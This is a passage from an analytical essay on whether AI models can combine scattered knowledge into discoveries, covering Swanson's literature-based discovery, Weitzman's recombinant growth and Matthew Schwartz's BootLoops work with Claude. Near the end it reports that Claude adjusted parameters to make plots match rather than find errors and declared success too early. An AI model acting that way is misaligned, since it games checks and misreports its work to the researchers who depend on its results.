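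Hardly any organisation of fifty people works this way. Suppose such an organisation has a director and seven groups of seven, each with a leader who reports to the director. If everyone talks to everyone else in their own group, there are 21 pairs in each group and 147 in all. The leaders' conversations with the director bring the total to 154. Written specifications save more time. The engineers who design a pump need to know the width of the pipe and the pressure in it, but not why their colleagues chose them.

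The 1,225 pairs therefore don't measure the work of running an institution, because institutions exist partly so that most pairs of people don't have to coordinate directly. The inventors on Jones's patents barely have this problem, since three people make only three pairs.

The organisation's losses are less visible. In the example, 1,071 pairs of people never talk directly, though most of them have nothing useful to tell each other. But if a chemist in one group knows the answer to a question in another, the information has to pass through her leader, the director and the other group's leader, and each of them has to see why it matters. Often nobody will know that one group has the question and another has the answer. A single system that had learned everything the fifty people have written down could in principle compare any two pieces of it without going through a manager.

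### Hierarchies as a way of finding the expert

The economist Luis Garicano explains differently why organisations have layers. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000), he shows that a hierarchy is a natural solution when workers run into problems they can't solve and it is hard to find out who can. The workers who make the product learn to deal with the most common or easiest problems, and they pass the others to specialised problem solvers.

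The scarce resource in this account is the expert's time. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of research that followed the original model, point out that knowledge can be used repeatedly, while the person who has it can work only so many hours. In a company that repairs lifts, for example, each technician might meet ten faults a day and be able to fix nine. Teaching a technician to fix the tenth would take a year, so the company trains one expert, whom the technicians call when they are stuck. If each call takes 15 minutes, the expert can support 32 technicians in an eight-hour day. If better telephones or clearer descriptions cut the call to five minutes, she can support 96.

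The company gives its technicians directions instead of an education, an idea Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg take from the economist Harold Demsetz. They also use it to explain changes in American wages since the late 1980s. Better communication lets top experts serve more people and earn more, while the workers below them need to know less, so their pay becomes more similar. Other economists attribute the same changes to computers taking over routine tasks, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg consider the two explanations compatible.

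They also cite evidence from real firms. In US law firms, more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams, as the model predicts. When French firms grow, wages at each level change very differently depending on whether the firm adds a layer of management. Neither finding shows that firms choose the best structure, and a laboratory experiment suggests that people need time to find it, even in a small group with a simple task. Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) had groups decide what each member should learn and how to use it. When the work called for varied knowledge, the best arrangement was for one member to learn the rare parts and help the others when needed. Most groups eventually reached an efficient division of labour, but some settled on an inefficient one.

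A language model changes the numbers in the lift example considerably, because it can answer many technicians at once and they don't have to work out whom to ask. But the company can replace the telephone line with the model, so premise 2 doesn't imply that only an institution's rivals will avoid the work of combining experts.

### What the cost of institutions pays for

Courts and journals deliberately create conflict to help them reject bad claims. A defence lawyer looks for weaknesses in the prosecution's case, and a journal may send a paper to a reviewer who has spent years defending the opposite theory. Becker and Murphy, by contrast, treat conflict between team members as a drawback.

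Checking works best when reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one fault in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given fault only 0.8% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, all three can miss it nearly 20% of the time. Human experts who trained together share some blind spots, but copies of one model probably share more, because they learned from the same text in the same way. Telling one copy to criticise another's work may catch careless errors, but it is less likely to catch an error that both copies learned in training.

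Having many institutions also spreads risk. If five laboratories try different approaches to a vaccine, each with an independent 20% chance of success, there is a 67% chance that at least one will work, compared with 20% if a single planner puts all the money into one approach. A planner with broad knowledge could fund all five, but it would have to keep paying for approaches it considered worse than its favourite. Independent laboratories pursue different approaches without instruction because their directors believe in them. In Jones's model, inventors also spread themselves around the circle of knowledge without being told to, because they want to avoid duplicating one another's work.

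Real institutions often waste these advantages. Companies silence internal critics, and several funders may back the same fashionable idea. An AI system that could compare all the options might sometimes do better, but the evidence so far on how AI affects researchers' choices is not encouraging. *Risky Business*, an article from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), describes a January 2026 study in *Nature* by James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues, who used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41 million papers. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many articles as those who did not, and their careers advanced faster, but AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. This may partly reflect which fields have enough data for AI tools, or which kinds of scientist adopt them early. The study also concerns people using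 AI, not a system choosing its own research. Still, tools that help each researcher publish more could leave science as a whole exploring fewer ideas.

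## Connections left unmade in the published record

Premise 3 is that valuable combinations of existing knowledge remain unmade. Like groups in a large company, researchers in two fields can miss each other's answers, even when both halves of an answer are in print. Don Swanson, a physicist and professor of library science at the University of Chicago, used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for a conclusion that follows from published findings nobody has put together. He published the best-known example in 1986.

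### Fish oil and Raynaud's phenomenon

In people with Raynaud's phenomenon, the fingers and toes react too strongly to cold. The skin turns white as it loses its blood supply, then blue, then red as it warms up. The primary form occurs by itself, while the secondary form results from another disease, such as scleroderma, which hardens the skin.

Swanson started with articles about Raynaud's. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper about software for biomedical discovery, he found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red cells unusually stiff. He then searched for articles on these blood properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes another link, through platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot.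 Platelets tend to clump together in Raynaud's patients, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces the clumping. Swanson was the first to suggest in print that fish oil might help these patients.

His argument relied on 25 articles about what fish oil does to blood and 34 about how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. To check that the two groups were isolated from each other, he used the Science Citation Index, a database that records which articles cite which. Eugene Garfield, who founded the company that produced the index, explained the method in Clarivate's *Linking literatures* (1994). Two literatures are isolated if neither cites the other and later articles seldom or never cite them together.

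A patient reader could get through the 59 articles in a few weeks, so the amount of reading was not the obstacle. Raynaud's specialists and nutrition researchers studying fish oil had little reason to read each other's work. Someone who already knew both sets of findings would still have had to think of them together, but would not have had to look for the second set. Somebody may also have made the connection and never written it down. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, accept this and say their claims are about the printed record, not what anyone privately thought.

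Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College then tested fish oil in a double-blind trial of 32 patients and published the full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, the placebo. The researchers exposed the patients' hands to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in one finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

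Only patients with primary Raynaud's benefited. Among them, 5 of the 11 who took fish oil stopped having attacks in the cold test, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05, which is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if fish oil did nothing. That may overstate the evidence, because Fisher's exact test, a common choice for such small groups, gives about 0.16 for the same counts. Finger blood pressure in very cold water was also 32 mm Hg higher with fish oil (p = 0.02).

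Swanson claimed the trial as support for his method in a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). The letter quoted a sentence from an early summary of the trial that referred to Raynaud's patients in general. The full paper supports the narrower claim that his reading had produced a hypothesis worth a trial, and that the hypothesis seemed to be right for some of the patients.

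### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988, Swanson published eleven indirect links between migraine and a lack of magnesium. One involved spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that moves across the surface of the brain. Some articles reported that magnesium can inhibit these waves, and others that the waves may play a part in migraine attacks. By 1996, according to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 research groups had found either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took more of it. *Magnesium and Migraine* (Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that includes randomised, placebo-controlled trials and concludes that supplements help.

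Magnesium has done better than fish oil as a treatment, but it is a weaker example of undiscovered knowledge, because doctors had already published its connection to migraine. Swanson (2011) describes two early publications in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*. A 1967 book about magnesium contained six sentences on stopping migraine attacks with an injection. In 1973, a doctor named Vosgerau reported in a German journal that injections had quickly ended the attacks of 10 patients. Other articles cited his report only twice over the next 15 years.

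Swanson's 1988 paper discussed Vosgerau's report and two other neglected articles on magnesium and migraine. Over the next ten years, about 57 articles cited at least one of the three, and all but two also cited Swanson, so his paper probably revived interest in them.

Swanson guessed that researchers had ignored Vosgerau's report because too little was known in 1973 about how magnesium could influence migraine. Swanson's eleven links offered possible mechanisms. Reading across fields gave researchers a reason to take an old idea seriously, but the idea came from doctors treating patients. A system with broad knowledge might do a lot of useful work of this kind. Neglected reports are also easier to assess than new hypotheses, because someone has already tried the treatment on at least a few people.

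### How software looks for connections

Swanson's method is known as the A-B-C scheme. If one literature shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C, then A may affect C. In the Raynaud's case, A is fish oil, C is Raynaud's, and B is something that connects them, such as blood viscosity.

This gives only a hypothesis, because the effect of A on B might be too small to matter, or A might also affect C in the opposite direction through something else. For example, clinical evidence suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin might protect people against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect link by which it could make patients' thinking worse. A trial could show which effect is larger, but reading more articles might not.

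A search can be open or closed. In an open search, a researcher starts with a disease and follows the possible Bs to treatments she had not thought of. In a closed search, she already suspects a treatment and looks for Bs that would explain how it works. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help with both. For a closed search, it took the titles of articles about A and about C from MEDLINE, a medical database that then had 8 million records, and listed the words that occurred in both sets, leaving out about 5,000 common or uninformative words. A person then read the matching titles side by side, and had to know the subject well to see which matches meant anything.

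Later programs use more than the words in titles. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who work on such tools, describe several in an essay for the OECD. SemBT extracts statements about how things are related and combines them with measurements of gene activity. Mine the Gap! looks for pairs of topics within one field that researchers often study separately but have never discussed in the same article. In materials science, a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used the text of millions of publications to represent words as lists of numbers. The method had no built-in knowledge of chemistry, but it could identify existing materials that might be good at converting heat into electricity.

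Preiss (2025), in *A hybrid approach to literature-based discovery*, uses language models to extract factual statements from article abstracts and to discard unpromising pairs of concepts. Compared with older extraction software, this method captured more of the relations in the abstracts and left fewer candidate pairs. A shorter list saves time only if it still contains the good candidates, and a model that judges pairs by what usually goes together could discard the surprising ones. Because a researcher set up the search, the results provide little evidence about whether models notice connections unprompted, which is a question for premise 4.

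### Many candidates and few discoveries

Indirect links proved very easy to find. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, used 12.9 million MEDLINE records to build a network of 112,805 objects such as genes, diseases and drugs. Two objects counted as associated if they occurred in the same title or abstract, which gave 10.9 million associations, an average of about 193 per object. If each of those led to 193 different objects, two steps would reach about 37,000 objects, a third of the network. In practice, many second steps lead to the same objects, which lowers the total, but some objects have far more associations than average, which raises it. The word "blood" occurs in 17.5% of the records. Wren concludes that most objects are indirectly connected to most others, and that the difficulty is deciding which connections are worth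 examining.

Wren compares how often two terms occur together with how often they would by chance. If P(A) and P(B) are the shares of records that mention each term, and P(AB) is the share that mentions both, the score is P(AB) divided by P(A) × P(B). Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the articles about a disease mention blood, as do 17.5% of all records. The score is 0.20/0.175, or about 1.1, so the association is hardly stronger than chance. If 2% of the articles mention a rare protein that occurs in only 0.01% of all records, the score is 200. For a chain from A to B to C, Wren found that the lower of the two links' scores was the best guide to the strength of known associations. He also warns that rare terms can get very high scores by accident.

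Even a very good filter leaves many bad candidates, as another invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 concepts form about 50 million pairs, and 1 pair in 100,000 is useful, for a total of 500. A filter that keeps 90% of the useful pairs and only 1% of the rest would leave 450 useful pairs among about 500,000 candidates. A researcher would have to examine about 1,100 candidates, on average, to find one useful pair. At ten minutes each, the whole list would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

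A screen that kept 99% of the useful pairs would hardly help, because those 495 pairs would still be among about 500,000 candidates. Letting through only 0.1% of the useless pairs would help far more, leaving about 112 candidates for every useful one. Adding a second screen as good as the original screen would reduce this to about 13, provided that the two make independent mistakes.

The cost of testing matters just as much. If a laboratory can test each candidate for $100, finding one useful pair with the original screen costs about $110,000. If each test is a $1 million clinical trial, it costs $1.1 billion. A broad search is therefore most promising where tests are cheap. In mathematics, for example, software can check formal proofs, so a system can try many bad ideas. In medicine, researchers have to reject nearly all the candidates before any patient takes a drug.

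Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, expect judgement to be the part of scientists' ability that is hardest for AI to reproduce. They think AI does best where it can interpolate from large amounts of data, and worst where data are sparse. Data are often sparse on a connection between two fields whose researchers have ignored each other, because nobody has studied the two subjects together. But their view of AI's limits is an assumption about roughly the next ten years, not something they measured, and the models are improving quickly.

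Nobody knows what share of pairs is useful. Swanson calculated that the standard medical subject headings allow more than 300 million combinations of a disease and a substance. In a pilot study, he searched for articles from 1965 to 1987 on 846 of these pairs, nearly all chosen at random. He found nothing for 789 pairs. He found five or fewer articles for 36 of the others, and nine of those 36 had articles that other researchers had rarely cited. Four of the nine involved migraine or magnesium, which he had deliberately included as a known case. Poor health kept him from finishing the work, and he had not yet established whether any of the other neglected findings deserved renewed attention.

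### Recombination and economic growth

The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on the same arithmetic in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), since doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. In his model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross two varieties to get a third, and people can combine the successful results again.

The number of possible combinations eventually far exceeds what anyone can afford to develop. Growth then depends on the resources a society puts into making promising combinations usable. Weitzman's theory therefore supports premise 3, since most possible combinations remain untried, but it gives little reason to expect large gains from a machine that only proposes more of them. The machine would also have to make combinations cheaper to develop, or pick better ones.

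Agrawal and colleagues consider only steady growth rates in their model because, they note, models of this kind can easily be made to predict explosive growth. They would count even a rise in long-term growth from 2% to 4% a year as transformational. They model the productivity of science by multiplying together how well scientists generate questions, generate ideas, design experiments and test the results, so poor testing limits productivity even when ideas are abundant.

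### Unusual combinations and citations

The largest body of evidence on whether unusual combinations succeed comes from citations. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often the pair occurs across science with how often it would occur if the citations were shuffled. Two economics journals are a conventional pair, while an economics journal and an insect biology journal are probably an unusual one. The researchers then recorded how conventional each paper's typical pair was and how unusual its most unusual pairs were.

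"Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact" counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited. Papers that cited mostly very conventional pairs of journals, but also some unusual ones, became hits about 9% of the time, nearly twice the average rate. Papers with neither quality became hits about 2% of the time. Papers with unusual pairs but without the conventional ones did only slightly better than average. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material.

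This suggests that breadth helps most as a small amount of outside knowledge added to deep knowledge of one field. That fits the pivot penalty Hill and colleagues found, since researchers who leave their field entirely lose the conventional base. If the same holds for AI, a model may achieve more by giving a specialist one idea from another field than by mixing many fields evenly.

Citations, however, are a poor measure of whether a combination is true or useful. Vosgerau's report on magnesium received two citations in 15 years and then 14 in the next ten, although the report itself was unchanged. Authors also cite papers they think are wrong. Ambitious, well-funded teams may both read more widely and attract more citations, so the unusual pairs may not be the cause of their success. The sample also leaves out every combination that failed in the laboratory and was never published. The 9%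 figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many untried combinations would work.

### How little has changed in practice

Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses that the leading groups and a few others have published using literature-based discovery, and say that experiments have confirmed some of them. They also report 1,928 publications on the field, mostly about methods. They credit the field with the basic strategy of drug repurposing, finding new uses for existing drugs. If they are right, it has indirectly influenced medicine much more than the 25 hypotheses suggest. But they are assessing their own field, and doctors had been finding new uses for old drugs by accident long before it began.

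Fish oil has not become an established treatment for Raynaud's. More than twenty years after Swanson's paper, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) found only three randomised trials of essential fatty acids, which include those in fish oil. EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon* (2024) lists no principal natural treatment and puts fish oil among eight "other proposed" ones, along with acupuncture and vitamin C.

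Past finds may be few because few valuable connections remain, or because few people are looking, which Smalheiser and colleagues give good reasons to suspect. Biomedical researchers have made little use of the tools, which take some training and which developers mostly present at conferences those researchers don't attend. Universities don't teach biomedical students to search systematically for new hypotheses. A language model that anyone can question in ordinary English removes some of these obstacles, so the small number of past finds is weak evidence against premise 3. The Raynaud's and migraine cases show that connections worth testing had gone unmade or unnoticed in medicine, but not how many remain or how valuable they are.

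Even with better tools, the further a hypothesis is from what people already know, the less likely it is to be true, and the harder it is to persuade a laboratory to spend money on testing it. Hypotheses closer to existing knowledge are often right, but specialists think of them without help. For example, when doctors learned that the steroid dexamethasone helped patients with COVID-19, it was easy to guess that similar steroids might help too.

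## Whether models make those connections

Premise 4 is that models can find valuable combinations of existing knowledge and use them. The most direct challenge is still a question from a 2023 interview, in which Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why models that had memorised so much had not combined any of it into a discovery. Patel imagined a cure found by noticing that two published findings fit together, which is the kind of connection Swanson looked for by hand. In February 2025, Marginal Revolution reported that Patel had still received no good answers.

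The simplest explanation for the lack of examples is that nobody had asked for such connections. A chatbot answers the question it is given, and few people ask for a link between two subjects they have no reason to connect. If that is the whole problem, it is easy to fix by asking. But the essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *LLM Daydreaming* that tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since November 2022. One might expect a few of them to have come across an example by accident.

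### Thinking between prompts

Gwern suggests two other explanations. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from its own work. He compares this to the amnesia of people who can't form new memories, and knows of none who have produced major new work. A model also does nothing between prompts, while people go on thinking even when they aren't working on anything, as when a good reply comes to mind hours too late.

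He guesses that the brain constantly considers pairs of memories together and brings the result to consciousness only if it is interesting. He admits he doesn't know whether this happens, but an AI version would be easy to build. A program draws two passages at random from a database and prompts a model for a connection between them that isn't obvious. A second model, the critic, scores the answer from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best answers to the database, where it can pair them with other passages.

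Gwern thinks drawing two passages at a time is enough, because good answers go back in. The bakery plan in the first section joined three facts, but two of them (dough can rise overnight in the cold, and night work is expensive) already make a useful idea, and the price of electricity can be added later. The loop would miss a combination of three facts if no two of them were interesting together, but Gwern thinks this may be too rare to worry about.

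The main drawback is the cost, since nearly every pair is worthless. Gwern's rough upper estimate is 20 times the cost of ordinary use, though in the same passage he allows for a hundredfold, and neither figure comes from a measurement. A database of a million passages contains about 500 billion pairs. At a tenth of a cent per pair, going through them once would cost $500 million, and $1 million would cover only 0.2% of them.

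The critic also has the base-rate problem that Swanson's successors ran into, and the loop makes it worse because a program that keeps generating ideas until one gets a high score will find the critic's mistakes as well as real discoveries. Gwern recognises this danger and suggests that an outside judge might have to review ideas before the program saves them.

If the loop worked, its results would be private at first. Gwern expects AI companies to use it to produce training data for smaller, cheaper models. Competitors often copy a model by collecting its answers to many questions, but they couldn't easily copy these findings because they wouldn't know what to ask.

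A more pessimistic answer to Patel is that a model can recall facts without connecting them, just as a student can recite two theorems without seeing that together they solve a problem. The failures on two-hop questions fit this view, at least for models that can't write out their steps. If it is right, better questions and background loops would mostly produce more text rather than new connections.

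These answers lead to different expectations about what happens when someone does ask a model persistently and has experts check the results. Several people have tried this since 2025.

### Old proofs and new ones

Mathematics is a good place to start because other people can check the answers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the announcement. Bloom's site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed.

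The claim was wrong, but GPT-5's work was useful. Mathematicians often fail to find an old proof because its author stated the result in different words or was working on something else. Hinton's point about search applies here. Vosgerau's report on magnesium was neglected in the same way.

Problem 281 on Bloom's list is a better test of whether models connect existing results. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof. A reader of the site then noticed that the result also followed from two old theorems, one that Erdős had published with Harold Davenport in 1936 and another by C. A. Rogers that appeared in a book in 1966. The model had used a different route and did not make this connection. It is a nearly pure example of undiscovered public knowledge, since both theorems had been in print for decades and Erdős, who posed the problem, had co-written one of them.

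OpenAI has since released mathematics on a much larger scale, publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* in October 2026. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even when a proof passes the Lean check, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, that the result is new and that it is useful. They are very unlikely to have done this for all 722 manuscripts within days of publication.

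Willison (2026) quotes an even larger claim by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who believes that he and Anthropic's Claude have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Alpöge says they have also formalised the argument, which should make it easier to check, but a proof this important needs confirmation from people who had no part in it.

If these results hold up, they will be strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence that breadth helps, because a system could prove new theorems by being very good at mathematics alone.

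### Looking for problems that suit the model

In *Vibe physics* (March 2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described a more direct test of breadth. He supervised Claude through a theoretical physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, with more than 110 drafts. He found Claude capable but careless enough that judging its accuracy required an expert in the subject. At one point, Claude adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors.

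In a guest post for Anthropic, *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes a different approach he tried that summer. He looked for problems that suited Claude instead of making it work like a human physicist. According to Sina's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), these are often problems that one field is stuck on but that mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists solved long ago. In effect, he used premise 3 as a research plan.

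The result is BootLoops, a collection of programs for exact calculation that an AI agent can run and extend. Schwartz (2026), in *BootLoops*, says that most of the programs are new and that Claude wrote them. Many carry out methods that researchers had described in papers without releasing the code. Claude's weights don't change, but each new program stays in the collection for later problems, so the system improves with use. This partly answers Gwern's objection about amnesia.

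### The same integral in physics and statistics

The project's central connection is between particle physics and statistics. Physicists who want to predict the outcome of a collision between particles draw Feynman diagrams, each of which represents one way the collision could happen. Every diagram corresponds to an integral, which adds up contributions over a continuous range of possibilities. After a standard change of variables, the integral has the form

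∫ P₁(x)^a₁ × P₂(x)^a₂ × … dx

where each P is a polynomial, an expression such as 1 − x or x² + 3x, and each *a* is the power to which it is raised. The shape of the diagram determines the polynomials. The powers depend partly on how often the factor for each line of the diagram occurs.

The same form appears when statisticians compare two explanations of some data. Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. If it is fair, the probability of that exact sequence is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. If it is biased and lands heads with probability *x*, the probability is x⁸(1 − x)². Since *x* is unknown, a statistician can treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average this probability over all of them, which gives 1/495. Statisticians call this average the evidence for the explanation. The data are about 2.1 times as probable if the coin has an unknown bias as if it is fair. Someone who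 thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should now give bias a probability of about two-thirds.

That average is an integral of two polynomials, *x* and 1 − *x*, raised to the powers 8 and 2. More generally, when data consist of counts and the probability of each outcome is a polynomial in the unknown quantities, the evidence has the same form as a Feynman integral, with the counts as the powers.

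This is useful because physicists have worked out how to handle families of integrals that differ only in their powers. Integration by parts, a technique from calculus, gives equations that connect each integral to its neighbours, so a limited number of "master integrals" determine all the others. In the coin example, an eleventh toss that lands heads raises the first power from 8 to 9. Multiplying 1/495 by 9/12 gives the new answer, 1/660, without calculating another integral. Harder problems use the same idea with more complicated multipliers.

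One application is to evolutionary trees. A biologist compares the DNA of four species position by position and counts how often each pattern of matches and differences occurs. Those counts become the powers in three integrals, one for each way the species could have branched. Schwartz writes that biologists have estimated such integrals for thirty years by Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling and have an error that must also be estimated. The methods from physics give the answer as an exact fraction.

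According to UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints*, the toolkit showed that two possible trees for humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have exactly the same probability. Random sampling could never establish an exact tie. Biologists had long agreed that humans and chimpanzees are the closest relatives of the four, so the result is interesting for its method. That method needs much more computation with each added species, and the published package handles four, while biologists often build trees of hundreds.

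### Whether Claude saw something new

Sina reports that Schwartz knew these integrals were useful in cosmology and string theory, and that Claude pointed out their connection to statistics. If so, this is probably the best example in the project of a model making a connection its user had not thought of.

The connection was not entirely new, though. Schwartz cites statisticians who had written their models in this polynomial form and calculated such integrals exactly for small cases. In 2021, the mathematicians Bernd Sturmfels and Simon Telen published a paper on scattering amplitudes, which physicists calculate from Feynman diagrams, and a related problem in statistics. That problem is to find the most likely value of an unknown quantity. Claude may have recalled a connection that a few mathematicians already knew and brought it to biologists who did not know it. That resembles Swanson's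 work on magnesium more than his work on fish oil, and it could be just as useful.

Claude also needed prompting. According to Sina, it kept to logarithms, the simplest functions, until Schwartz urged it to try elliptic functions, which are much harder. As far as he knew, nobody had solved an elliptic Feynman integral using only his preferred method. The obstacle was that the knowledge this method required was scattered across several fields, and nobody had put it together. Claude extended its tools to the new functions, wrote some of the software and borrowed other parts from pure mathematics. The project produced exact formulas for 30 integrals in a few weeks, and Schwartz could find no earlier solution for 15 of them.

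### Why programs calculate every number

Claude plans each calculation, chooses and runs the programs, and writes any that are missing, but Schwartz never asks it to produce the numbers itself. A language model could produce a number that only looks plausible. A program's calculation can also be wrong, but anyone can rerun it.

Claude's formula for a Feynman integral has to agree with a separate numerical calculation to at least 30 digits, at points not used to derive it. A wrong formula would pass this test by luck about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and a persuasive explanation wouldn't help it pass. The project's formulas matched the published ones for all 15 integrals that other researchers had already solved.

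Ordinary computer arithmetic can fail without warning. Schwartz uses a known example, a sequence in which each number is calculated from the two before it. The hundredth number is almost exactly 6, which is the value the sequence approaches. A computer working to 16 digits calculates it as 100, because a tiny rounding error grows about seventeenfold at every step. Working to 50 digits still gives 100. BootLoops uses ball arithmetic, which attaches a guaranteed margin of error to every number. In this example, the margin becomes infinite when the computer uses too few digits, so the user knows not to trust the result.

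The same program often works in several fields. Annihilator, which Claude wrote for Feynman integrals, also handles the equations for evolutionary trees. Schwartz and two colleagues used it on a question open since 1939, about an integral that describes how often a random walker on a cubic grid returns to its starting point. G. N. Watson found a formula for a walker equally likely to move in all three directions. Mathematicians wanted a similar formula, a product of two functions called complete elliptic integrals, for a walker that moves at a different rate in each direction. Any such product satisfies a differential equation of order 4, meaning one with no derivatives higher than the fourth. Using the program, Schwartz and his colleagues proved that the simplest equation for the general integral has order 5 and doesn't break down into simpler ones, so no formula of that kind exists.

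Schwartz's claim that no result rests on the model's judgement is fair for the digits but too strong for the project as a whole. Claude wrote the programs, and a program with a bug can skip cases and still report that it has covered them all. Schwartz guards against this by planting cases with known answers and checking whether the program finds them. But agreement to 30 digits doesn't show that an equation describes a forest well.

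### What 36 manuscripts contain

Sina reports that over three months, Schwartz and 19 collaborators considered about 400 candidate problems and completed 36 manuscripts in 18 fields. About one candidate in eleven led to a manuscript. This rate can't be compared directly with the hit rate for random pairs of concepts, because Schwartz was looking for problems that suited his tools and a finished manuscript isn't necessarily a discovery.

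The Medicare project shows what the approach can do when the question is already clear. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, gives private insurance plans star ratings. Officials divide the plans' quality scores into groups, following a published rule that the scores within each group should be as similar as possible. This means minimising the sum of squared differences from each group's average. If the scores 60, 62, 64, 80, 82 and 95 are split into two groups, a boundary after 64 gives a total of about 141 and a boundary after 82 gives about 443, so the first is much better.

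With 500 different scores and five groups, there are about 2.6 billion ways to place the four boundaries. Schwartz writes that, in practice, people use approximate methods that may stop before reaching the best answer. An exact method has existed since 1958. It finds the best way to divide the first few scores, then uses that result to divide a slightly longer list, and so on, which avoids testing every arrangement.

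According to the preprint's own estimate, reported by UA.News, the exact boundaries could have saved taxpayers about $1 billion between 2025 and 2027. High ratings earn insurers bonus payments, so moving a boundary changes what the government pays. This is a good example of a valuable connection that nobody had made. The rule was public, the solution was almost seventy years old, and anyone with the scores can check the result on a computer.

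Other manuscripts have little to do with joining fields. In one, AI agents compiled a database of stress and tone covering more than 6,000 languages, over eight times as many as the largest earlier database. In another, Schwartz worked with the economists Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro on a system that reran the calculations behind 4,452 papers from five leading economics journals. Sina reports that 3,460 of the papers, or 78%, had at least one number that did not match. A mismatch can be trivial, so this doesn't mean that 78% of the conclusions are wrong. Both projects may be valuable, but they depend on Claude's speed and ability to write code, so they add little to the case for breadth.

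### "Met with a shrug"

In physics, Schwartz could tell when Claude was talking nonsense, which it often was. In other fields he found himself agreeing with it, so he looked for specialists, who nearly always told him that the mathematics was sound but the result was not very interesting.

The ecologist James O'Dwyer gave this verdict on a study of tropical forest. Ecologists use neutral theory to study how much of the rise and fall of tree species is due to chance. In 2005 Rampal Etienne published a formula that made exact tests possible in principle, but for twenty years nobody had been able to evaluate it for a large real forest. Claude did so for Barro Colorado Island in Panama, which ecologists have studied more thoroughly than any other tropical forest. The mix of species there was changing 4.5 times faster than the theory allows.

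O'Dwyer admired the calculation but, NDTV Profit reports, thought it would probably "be met with a shrug". Ecologists already knew that luck alone can't explain a real forest. He suggested subtracting the change that luck could explain and studying the rest, where competition and natural selection would show up. He, Schwartz and Claude then built a simple model of how trees live and die. The model fits the measurements well, and they are trying to extend it to other forests.

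In a similar case in genetics, Claude found an exact solution to a 1992 formula for how natural selection affects rare mutations, and applied it to DNA from about 730,000 people. Schwartz wrote to three biologists before his Harvard colleague Michael Desai joined the project. Desai also liked the mathematics more than the question, and proposed looking at pairs of neighbouring mutations on the same chromosome instead.

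Claude analysed 5.7 billion such pairs in the genomes of 113 people from the Gambia. The pairs departed from what the standard model of ancestry predicts. Gene conversion, in which a cell copies a short stretch of DNA from one chromosome onto its partner, could account for about 95% of the difference. Geneticists already knew about it, but according to Sina, nearly all the classic statistical methods based on linked mutations leave it out. If the finding holds up, it could affect how researchers reconstruct ancient populations and locate genes involved in disease.

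This is the strongest candidate in the project for the kind of discovery Patel was asking about. It required tools from pure mathematics that few geneticists know, which Claude supplied. But someone else had to identify the question worth asking, because Claude had chosen a different one. According to NDTV Profit, Schwartz advises researchers to supply the "taste" themselves, since Claude can't be trusted to judge what is interesting. Claude also declares success too early, misjudges how long a task will take and works through long calculations when it could build a faster tool.

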